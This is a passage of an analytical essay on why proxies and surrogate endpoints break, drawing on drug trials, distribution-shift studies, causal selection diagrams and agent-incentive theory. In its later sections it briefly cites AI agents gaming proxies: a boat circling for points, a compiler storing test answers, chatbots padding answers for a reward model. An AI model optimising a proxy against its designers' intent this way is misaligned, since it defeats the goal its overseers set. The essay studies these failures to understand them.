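Advanced cancers fall by 20% but deaths by only 11%, even though the surrogate mediates the whole effect. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome report benefits more than 40% larger than trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. The same dilution could also explain some of that gap.

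Trials can easily miss small effects. In Sasieni and colleagues' simulations of effective screening with a perfect surrogate, 76% of trials across all the cancers found a significant effect on advanced cancers and 37% found one on deaths. At least half of the trials that succeeded on the surrogate must therefore have failed on deaths, since (76 − 37)/76 = 51%. That is about the same as the failure rates in the table above, even though the simulated surrogate was perfect. Sasieni and colleagues also discuss a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening, in which the most advanced cancers became rarer but deaths did not fall. They argue that this result does not prove that stage is a poor surrogate, although people often cite it as proof.

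Chance probably explains less of the cardiovascular record. Researchers usually design an outcome trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they hope for. If all 44 treatments had worked as well as hoped, about nine of the later trials would have been negative, but 20 were. Many of these treatments must have worked less well than their developers expected, or not at all. It is unclear from the count how many had a weak effect and how many acted by a path that bypassed the surrogate.

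Harm is clearer evidence of a wrong pathway, because dilution can shrink a benefit but can't reverse it. Ciani and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that lowered blood sugar. In later trials it did not reduce cardiovascular risk, and more patients on the drug went to hospital with heart failure. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* adds aliskiren, which lowered blood pressure and protein in the urine but increased the risk of stroke in one trial, and sibutramine, which reduced weight but increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. With encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib, that makes six drugs. They show that pathways do break, but people picked them as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

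### Markers with little trial evidence behind them

Another approach is to count how many surrogates have good evidence behind them. The FDA publishes a list of surrogates that drug developers may use. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) took 37 markers from it, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses that compared treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on a clinical outcome. It found none for 22 of the markers. For the other 15, it found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Of the 59 pairs with an available correlation, only 10 had a strong one (r of at least 0.85, or R² of at least 0.72).

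Cancer surrogates have a similar record. In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020) found 194 approvals based on tumour shrinkage or delayed growth between 1992 and 2019. In 64 of them, the FDA accepted the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time. The surrogate had no documented correlation with survival in 39 of those 64 approvals and a consistently high correlation in only three.

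These are counts of missing or weak evidence, so they don't show that 22 of 37 markers have a faulty pathway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA officials say they also consider evidence about mechanism, including whether a marker lies on the causal pathway of the disease. The agency's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* warns that whether a surrogate is acceptable depends on the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments are available. In colorectal cancer, new treatments seem to have weakened a surrogate that had once been almost perfect.

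A correlation across trials is a poor test of a pathway. Sasieni and colleagues also simulated a case where the surrogate is useless because screening moves cancers from advanced to early stage but the patients die at the same rate as before.

| Average correlation between effects on advanced stage and on deaths | Perfect surrogate | Useless surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Ovary | 0.79 | 0.47 |
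| Bowel | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Liver | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Breast | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| All simulated cancers combined | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The useless surrogate for lung cancer has a higher correlation with deaths than the perfect one for breast cancer. Among the perfect surrogates, only the one for lung cancer would pass the 0.85 threshold. Useless surrogates correlate with deaths because of the same kind of noise as in Tripuraneni and colleagues' simulated platform tests. If a screened group happens to include fewer people prone to advanced cancer, it will also have fewer deaths. A regression line distinguished perfect from useless surrogates better than the correlation did. For a 15% fall in advanced cancers, the upper limit for the relative risk of death averaged 0.93 with a perfect surrogate. With a useless one it averaged 1.03, which means screening might not reduce deaths.

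A surrogate that predicted outcomes perfectly in past trials can still fail in a new programme if the pathway between them changes. Sasieni and colleagues imagine using the share of people who attend screening as the surrogate. If being screened cuts a person's risk of dying from cancer by 30%, a trial with 40% attendance will reduce deaths by 12% and one with 80% attendance by 24%, so attendance predicts the benefit exactly. A new programme then has excellent attendance, but its clinics are so overwhelmed that nobody is diagnosed before symptoms appear, and screening saves no one. No analysis of the earlier trials could have revealed this change, but anyone who asked how attendance saves lives would have thought to check the clinics.

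### How to split a loss of accuracy

Machine-learning researchers can measure how much of a failure comes from a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. The model was right 70% of the time there but only 61% of the time in Maryland. Accuracy may have dropped because Maryland has more people of a type that is hard to predict, or because people of the same type have different chances of having a job there.

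Their method compares the two settings only on the kinds of cases that both contain. If a hospital that treats no children trains a risk model and another hospital starts using it, the comparison leaves out any children the second hospital treats.

| | Share of patients, first hospital | Wrong predictions, first hospital | Share of patients, second hospital | Wrong predictions, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
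| Adults under 70 | 80% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Adults over 70 | 20% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| Children | 0% | – | 20% | 40% |
| All patients | 100% | 13% | 100% | 26% |

The error rate doubles, from 13% to 26%. To divide the 13 extra points:

1. Build a shared mix of patients. With p for a type's share at the first hospital and q for its share at the second, give each type a weight of p × q / (p + q). That comes to 0.27 for younger adults, 0.13 for older ones and 0 for children, so the shared mix is two-thirds younger and one-third older adults.
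2. Apply the first hospital's error rates to this mix. The average is 15%, which is 2 points higher than before. These 2 points come from a change in inputs, because the second hospital has more of the older patients whom the model already found difficult.
3. Keep the shared mix but switch to the second hospital's error rates. The average rises to 20%. These 5 points come from the change in P(Y | X), since the patients are of the same types and only the hospital differs.
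4. Switch to the second hospital's real mix, which brings the average to 26%. The last 6 points are again a change in inputs, and most of them come from the children.

The change in P(Y | X) therefore accounts for 5 of the 13 points, or 38%. Real records contain too many variables for a table like this, so Cai and colleagues train a second program to predict which setting each case came from. They give the most weight in the shared mix to the cases that are hardest to classify.

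Each part needs a different repair. If the 2 points were the main problem, the repair could be to reweight the first hospital's data and retrain the model. Repairing the 5 points would require new outcome data from the second hospital, or a new variable that explains the difference, and repairing the 6 points would require data on children.

Singh and colleagues use a simpler two-part split. It first applies the old error rates to the new patients, then switches to the new error rates. This split would not work here because the first hospital has no error rate for children. But their method also searches for subgroups in which accuracy fell sharply, which is useful because a small average loss can hide a large loss in one subgroup.

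### Census data, images and one change over time

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide the largest relevant count in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, using their WhyShift datasets. They trained models on tabular data from one place and tested them on data from another, and accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of places. A change in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the loss in about 87% of those pairs, and for more than 60% of the loss in about 70% of them. Their introduction gives 80% instead of 87%, so the 87% figure is best treated as approximate. The 2025 version of the paper covers 172 pairs in eight datasets and still finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind of shift.

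In one of their examples, a model lost 10.3 points of accuracy when they moved it to Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 points once they added a variable for how well each person spoke English. Most of the apparent change in the relation between inputs and outcome was therefore a difference in a variable missing from the model. An analyst who had recorded English ability from the start would have attributed much of the loss to a change in inputs, as would an analyst who had recorded headlines on the news site.

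The result does not hold for every kind of data. In the one comparison over time, between 2010 and 2017, the change in P(Y | X) caused only 13% of the loss, and changes in the inputs caused the rest. A single comparison can't show that time generally matters less than place. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three census datasets and again found that changes in P(Y | X) were more common than input shifts, which dominate in images. Its explanation is that an image usually contains everything needed to label it, while a table leaves out variables that matter. For example, age and education alone don't determine what somebody earns.

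### Why this is only indirect evidence about rewards

WhyShift's figure of about 87% does not show what share of proxy failures are pathway changes. WhyShift measures differences between places where nobody was trying to get a high score from the model, such as Puerto Rico, so it provides little evidence about how often optimisation finds a new route to a proxy. The 169 pairs also have large losses by design, so the figure does not apply to smaller losses.

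Outcomes can also worsen without a loss of accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, more patients died even though the model's accuracy improved, so there would have been no loss of accuracy to divide.

How much of a failure is attributed to the pathway also depends on what counts as an input. A reward model that scores a chatbot's answers takes the question and the full text of the answer as inputs. If training makes the chatbot pad every answer, the answers change while people's opinion of any given answer stays the same, so Cai and colleagues' method would attribute the whole loss to inputs. If a developer had recorded only the questions, the same loss would count as a pathway change. A reward model is more like an image classifier than a census model here, because its input contains nearly everything that people judge. Input shifts may well dominate for reward models too, but that would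 reflect how much the input includes and would not make padding easier to prevent.

### Where the old and new inputs do not overlap

The model was wrong about 40% of the children in the hospital example, and the method counts their part of the loss as a change in inputs. But the second hospital may treat children unusually, in which case a model trained on children elsewhere would have failed too. The first hospital never treated children, so we can't tell from its data.

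*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* states this as a theorem. An earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), had already stated it. A set of data determines P(Y | X) only for inputs that can occur in it. For any other input, the probability could be any number from 0 to 1 without contradicting the data. If 20% of the new cases lie outside the old range, the average of the old P(Y | X) over the new cases can vary by 20 percentage points, depending on the numbers chosen for that 20%. The size of the change in P(Y | X) is then undefined, and collecting more data of the old kind doesn't help.

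The proposed solution pairs old cases with new ones so that the total distance between paired inputs is small, then measures how much the outcomes differ within the pairs. This always gives a definite number, which the researchers use to set an upper limit on how much a model's error can grow, provided that neither its predictions nor the measure of error jumps.

But the number no longer distinguishes a changed rule from an unfamiliar input. Suppose the probability of the outcome equals the input x in both settings, but x is 0.2 in all the old cases and 0.8 in all the new ones. Every pair then matches an old case with a 20% probability to a new case with an 80% probability, so the method reports a shift of 0.6 in the relation between inputs and outcome, even though the rule hasn't changed. That is acceptable for limiting a model's error, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether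 the pathway broke.

Strong optimisation tends to lead to cases that the old data barely covers. Gao and colleagues picked the best of up to 60,000 answers. A developer who had asked people to rate 1,000 ordinary answers would have had less than a 2% chance of including even one from the top 1 in 60,000 by proxy score. The boat circling in its lagoon and the compiler that had stored its test answers were also unlike anything their designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee also stops holding for such cases. The harder an agent optimises a proxy, the less the old data can show whether the mix of cases or the pathway is at fault, so somebody has to measure the outcome in the new cases.

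### Which failures get counted

Every rate given so far depends on who measured the outcome and who published the result. An invented example shows how much publication alone can distort a rate. Suppose a group of companies runs 1,000 long tests, and the effect reverses in 50 of them, or 5%. The companies publish 40% of the reversals but only 4% of the other results. Readers then see 20 reversals and 38 other results, and might conclude that about a third of effects reverse.

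Netflix's results are less open to this bias because Zhang and colleagues reported on a large set of tests, not just the surprising ones. But their short follow-up causes the opposite error, because it misses reversals that take longer to appear.

Long follow-up is rare in medicine too. Only 27% of the 220 cardiovascular trials were followed by an outcome trial. In Chen and colleagues' list, 113 of the 194 cancer approvals had no reported result on survival or how patients said they felt. Naci and colleagues note that the trials meant to confirm an accelerated approval often use a surrogate themselves, so a drug can pass both stages without anyone learning whether it prolongs life. Joshua Wallach, the lead researcher on the 37 markers, wants the FDA's list to summarise the evidence for each marker or make clear that there is none (quoted in Jordan, 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence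 Necessary for Surrogate Markers*).

Outcome trials of cardiovascular treatments followed positive and negative surrogate results at similar rates, 28% (44 of 157) and 24% (15 of 63) respectively. Other kinds of selection could still affect the count. A company may drop a drug after an early sign of harm, which would keep some of the worst failures out of the count, or critics may demand an outcome trial because they already suspect a problem.

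Failures can also take longer to resolve than successes. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval and 30 had been withdrawn. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8. Naci and colleagues studied six breast cancer approvals, and the average time to a decision was 16 months when the drug prolonged survival and 36 months when it didn't. If that pattern is general, failures are overrepresented among the approvals still awaiting a decision, and a failure rate based only on decided cases is too low.

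## Whether causal models can predict a break

A developer could not tell from an average failure rate, even a reliable one, whether a particular proxy is about to fail. That requires a forecast about one pathway. Genetic forecasts of this kind for blood lipids were right about HDL and apparently wrong about lipoprotein(a). Some more general methods start from a causal diagram and others from earlier studies that measured both the proxy and the outcome, but all of them require knowledge or assumptions from outside the data.

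### Marking where two settings may differ

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when researchers can apply an experimental result to a population they can only observe. They complain that earlier writers mostly listed threats to such a transfer, which sounds prudent, and rarely risked criticism by stating assumptions that would permit it.

Their own tool, the selection diagram, is a causal diagram with extra squares. A square pointing at a variable means the mechanism that determines that variable may differ between the two settings. Leaving the square out makes the stronger claim that the mechanism is the same in both.

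Suppose that a trial in one city finds that a drug prevents 2 heart attacks per 100 younger patients and 6 per 100 older ones. In that city 80% of patients are younger, so the drug prevents 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 heart attacks per 100 patients overall. In a second city only 40% are younger. If the only square points at age, the formula for the second city is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z),

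where z is the age group and the star marks the second city. This is the reweighting from the news site again, and it gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 heart attacks prevented per 100.

Now suppose that doctors in the second city already give most older patients another drug that prevents the same heart attacks, so the new one prevents only 1 per 100 of them. The true effect is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, but the forecast is still 4.4. Reweighting by age can't correct this, because the error is in the effect assumed for older patients. The first city's trial and the second city's age records would be the same whether the new drug prevented 6 heart attacks or 1 per 100 older patients in the second city. To prove that an effect cannot be transported, Pearl and Bareinboim look for a case like this, in which two models match on all the available data but give different effects.

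If the diagram marks heart attacks with a square, researchers therefore need new outcome data. Ordinary records from the second city are enough if no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and who has a heart attack. If doctors there tend to give the drug to sicker patients, researchers need another trial.

The same data can also require different formulas, depending on why two populations differ. Suppose the researchers recorded fluency in the local language instead of age, and that in the first city all the older patients and none of the younger ones were fluent. In the second city, 60% are fluent. If that is because its patients are older, the drug prevents 4.4 heart attacks per 100. If its patients are the same ages as in the first city but learn the language sooner, the first city's result applies without reweighting, and the drug prevents 2.8 per 100. Choosing between these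 estimates requires knowing why fluency differs.

Pearl and Bareinboim apply the method to surrogate endpoints. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol, say, predicts heart disease, companies rush to sell ways of lowering it, and the original drug's effect on cholesterol may then change. If nothing else changes, and nothing hidden affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the forecast is

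P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x),

where z is now the cholesterol level. Suppose that in the original trial 70% of treated patients reached a low level and 5% of those had a heart attack, compared with 15% of the rest. The overall risk on the drug was 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8%. If only 40% now reach a low level, it rises to 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 15 = 11%, and nobody has to wait for the heart attacks to find out.

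The formula works even if the drug also affects the heart directly, because the old trial's risks include that effect. But a different drug has direct effects of its own, so its diagram needs a square on heart attacks. Encainide and torcetrapib both needed such a square on the outcome. With the square, the method correctly gives no forecast from the proxy, but someone has to suspect a direct effect before drawing it. The surrogate index's comparability assumption likewise requires that there be no square on the outcome.

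Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two settings may differ is more demanding than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. A cautious analyst could put a square, which marks a possible difference, on every variable, but then no findings would carry over and the analyst would have to start again in the new setting.

### How large a change would reverse the result

An analyst who can't say whether a mechanism will change can still ask how much it would have to change to matter. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start with an old study that measured both the proxy and the outcome and a new one that measured only the proxy. Their method has four steps:

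1. For the treated and control groups in the old study, fit a curve that gives the average outcome at each proxy value.
2. Draw a random variation of each curve, within limits that the analyst sets on how far and how smoothly it may stray.
3. Use the varied curves to convert the new study's proxy values into outcomes, and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times and count how often the treatment turns out to be harmful.

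The share of harmful results is called the "resilience probability", a confusing name because a high value means the conclusion is fragile. The researchers also report the resilience bound, the effect that 90% of the simulated results exceed.

Their example uses two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. The proxy was the change in a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood over the same period. The old trial had data on both for 830 patients, while the new one had only the cell counts, for 352 patients. Adding the third drug was harmful in 7 of 500 simulations (1.4%), and the resilience bound was about 0.41, well above zero, so the surrogate paradox looks unlikely in the new trial.

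That conclusion depends heavily on the limits in step 2. The simulated effects are roughly normally distributed, so the two published figures imply an average of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the analyst let the curves deviate twice as far, the standard deviation would double to about 0.89, the chance of harm would rise to about 14%, and the bound would fall below zero. Hsiao and colleagues also find a negative bound when they allow larger and broader deviations. A single earlier study isn't enough to determine the right limits, so the 1.4% is better read as a test of how much change the conclusion can withstand than as the probability of harm.

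In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) estimate the limits from several past studies instead of choosing them. If the curves varied a lot between those studies, the method allows them to vary a lot in the next one. They tried it on data comparing two schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. The proxy was an 18-item symptom questionnaire, and the outcome was a 30-item one.

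The researchers held back data from two of the 28 psychiatrists. In one group of patients, the newer drug had done better on the short questionnaire but worse on the long one. In the other, it had done better on both. The estimated probability of this paradox was 15% for the first group and 2% for the second. The group with the paradox did get the higher estimate, but the standard errors were about 35 and 31 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish the two. The researchers also knew the results for both groups when they chose them.

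Simulations with known answers are more informative. With ten past studies of 200 patients each, fitting flexible curves usually gave estimates close to the truth. In one setting where the true probability of a paradox was 7.8%, the flexible method estimated 8.2%, but a version that assumed straight lines estimated 84%. The method also assumes that the next study will resemble a random draw from the same family as the past ones, which would not be true of a drug that harms patients through a path that none of the earlier treatments had.

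A third approach addresses a different gap in the data. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients survive on a drug and 50 of 100 survive without it. The drug may have saved ten people and harmed nobody. Or it may have saved all 50 who would otherwise have died and killed 40 of the 50 who would have lived. No trial can distinguish the two, because no patient both takes and doesn't take the drug. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) weight a surrogate by how useful it would be in the worst such case. If the surrogate might be misleading, its weight shrinks towards zero.

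They tested this on trials of kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. They learned the weight from one trial at a time and used it to forecast the treatment effect in a separate trial of low-protein diets, where the measured effect was 1.7.

| Trial used for learning | Patients | Share of variation the surrogate explains in the worst case | Worst-case forecast | Forecast under the usual assumption |
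|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A | 584 | 0.28 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| DAPA-CKD | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ALTITUDE | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

The usual assumption is that, among patients with the same recorded traits, how a patient would do on the treatment is unrelated to how they would do without it. In the last row, the worst-case method effectively did not use the surrogate. Its forecast of zero was wrong, but slightly closer to the measured effect than 3.9. Most of the forecasts are very imprecise, and even the measured effect has a standard error of 0.7.

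Liu and colleagues allow the mix of patients to differ between trials but assume that similar patients respond in the same way. In a selection diagram, every square would point at patients' traits and none at the outcome. The method is therefore robust to differences in patient mix that no trial can observe, but it does not protect against a pathway change. They also note that the method does not, on its own, rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox.

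### Which variables an agent gains by influencing

For a trained agent, the designer usually knows the formula for the reward, which makes another kind of diagram possible. A causal influence diagram adds the agent's decision and its utility, or reward, to the ordinary variables. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves a simple rule for reading one. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if arrows lead from the decision to X and on to the utility:

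decision → … → X → … → utility

In the paper's example, such a path runs through a student's class attendance and test result but not through illness.

The rule would have been useful for the sepsis policies, which earned reward for a lower SOFA score. The dose of a blood-pressure drug affects the score both through the patient's health and directly, because the dose is part of how SOFA is calculated. Anyone who had read the definition of SOFA could have included the direct path in a causal model before training.

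The arrows have to be the true causal ones, which data may not reveal. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply identical data whatever the agent does, but only one diagram in each pair gets the incentives right. The website can illustrate this. Suppose that good rankings always satisfy users and get clicks, while bad ones do neither. Satisfaction may cause the clicks, or the ranking may cause both separately:

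ranking → satisfaction → clicks

ranking → satisfaction, ranking → clicks

Any log the site could collect from these rankings would fit both diagrams. But a program rewarded for clicks gains by satisfying users only if the first diagram is correct. If the second is correct, the program would lose no reward by switching to a headline that draws the click but disappoints the reader.

The rule also shows only which incentives are possible, not how strong they are. In the boat race, a designer could have drawn an arrow from steering to hitting targets, bypassing progress along the course, but the diagram could not have shown whether circling earned more reward than racing. And the diagram describes what the reward favours, which may not be what the agent learns. In CoinRun, the path ran from the agent's moves through the coin to the reward, as the programmers wanted, but the agent still learned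 to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

### What a robust agent must have learned

If designers can't write down a correct causal model, perhaps a capable agent learns one anyway. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that it must, provided that it copes with enough changes to its environment. The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but steering a boat does not.
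- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The agent must do nearly as well as possible after every "local" change to every variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of such changes. A local change sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others. The agent may be told which change has occurred.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as those where a variable alters the spread of the payoffs but not their average.

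The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent has to say whether a simulated patient has a disease and scores a point for each correct answer. It should say yes whenever the probability is above one half. The researchers make every patient a non-smoker, then give the disease to a share q of them at random and leave the others alone. If non-smokers naturally have the disease at a rate p, the overall rate is

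q + (1 − q) × p.

The agent switches from no to yes at q = 37.5%, where this rate must equal 50%, so p = 20%. The researchers then make everyone a smoker, and the agent switches at about 16.7%, so p = 40%. They can infer from these two switches that smoking doubles the rate of the disease. With enough such questions, researchers can reconstruct the whole diagram of the variables that affect the payoff, including variables the agent can't observe.

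When an agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed in 1,000 small simulated environments that better agents yield more accurate models.

This doesn't mean that designers can write such a model before deployment. The theorem assumes that the agent is already robust, which is what the designers want to find out. To extract the model, they would have to observe the agent's decisions under a great many changes, and they would also need the outcomes to know that those decisions were good. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Without further assumptions, even unlimited data on two correlated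 variables usually aren't enough to tell which one causes the other.

The first condition also excludes most reinforcement-learning cases, where the agent's actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, and related work already covers them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that researchers can compute a model of the environment from an agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals, even if it sees only part of the environment and acts partly at random. The model's error shrinks with the square root of the planning depth, so the error is about half as large for an agent that can handle goals four times as deep. This result also assumes that the agent is already capable.

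The theorem also implies that a system will do poorly under some change in its environment if its implicit causal model is badly wrong about something that affects its payoff. For example, a reward model that treats length as a cause of quality will misjudge some answers, and the causal reward models for chatbots are meant to remove such errors. But the theorem doesn't show which change will expose an error, or whether that change will ever happen.

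### Routes that nobody drew

All these methods can fail if the causal graph omits an arrow, and there is evidence that missing variables matter in practice. Reddy and colleagues discuss a benchmark study by Nastl and Hardt, which used 16 real datasets. Models that used every available variable were more accurate than models restricted to plausible causes, in both familiar and new settings. In theory, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should hold up best in new settings. Reddy and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to hidden common causes, for which the extra variables can partly substitute.

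This is a good reason not to discard useful predictors from a forecast, but it doesn't apply to rewards. A predictor such as answer length becomes a problem once a chatbot earns reward for it.

Optimisation makes arrows missing from a causal model more dangerous because it favours the easiest route to the proxy, whether or not the designer has thought of it. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that developers can understand and address some proxy failures beforehand, those caused by random error or by pushing the proxy into an unfamiliar range. It advises checking against an outside measure before moving too far. It treats causal failures as an additional challenge. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi reach the compatible conclusion that a system which learns without taking the causal structure into account can end up optimising a proxy that is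 misaligned with the goal. They distinguish three such structures, but a designer still has to work out which one applies.

People also respond to being measured. According to the Lucas critique in economics, a relation estimated under one set of rules may not hold when the rules change, because people adjust their behaviour. If users may learn to distrust a feed, a selection diagram needs a square on their behaviour to show that it may change, and that square rules out a forecast from old data. If a platform's users, advertisers and writers are all adapting, an accurate diagram could have so many squares that little of what was learned from old data would carry over.

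### Testing the next improvement

A 2026 conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, evaluates a proxy by whether each proposed improvement in it matches an improvement in the outcome, rather than by whether the two are correlated. Its model is the Watt governor, which continually adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. On this view, optimising a proxy is useful for as long as improvements in it keep matching improvements in the outcome.

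The cleaning robot from the section on game-playing agents shows the difference. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.87 across the four stages in its table, which most people would find reassuring. But the last step raised the proxy by 4 and lowered the true reward by 4, so a designer who compared the two changes at each step would have rejected that step.

This is a better test than correlation, but it requires measuring the outcome at every step, so it detects a break instead of predicting one. It also can't detect the break until the outcome has been measured, which may take months or years.

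Even a partial diagram can shorten the wait by showing which measurement would settle a particular doubt. Pearl and Bareinboim regard this as the main use of their formulas. For one complicated diagram, the formula shows that researchers can leave two of the variables unmeasured and need only observations, not an experiment, from the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that background knowledge will often be incomplete, but argue that the analysis is still needed to find out what is missing.

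A team might send users a notification every seven days because seven-day engagement used to predict engagement at 60 days. A causal diagram could include an arrow from the notification straight to the day-seven visit. If the notification has no other effect, visits will rise on day seven and stay the same on days eight to thirteen. The team could check this within two weeks instead of two months.

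Researchers could test the sepsis policies by replacing the SOFA score's points for drug doses with a direct measure of blood pressure and checking whether the learned policy still beats the doctors. This test needs only existing records, but it would still be a comparison on a proxy. In the pneumonia project, marking the decision about who goes to intensive care with a square in the causal diagram would have shown that the death rate of asthmatic patients treated at home was missing.

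Researchers can't use a causal diagram to choose checks for a causal path that nobody suspects. A trial that measures the outcome itself can still detect harm caused through that path. The CAST researchers counted deaths, which included the effect of every path from the drug to death, so they could detect a harm that they could not explain.
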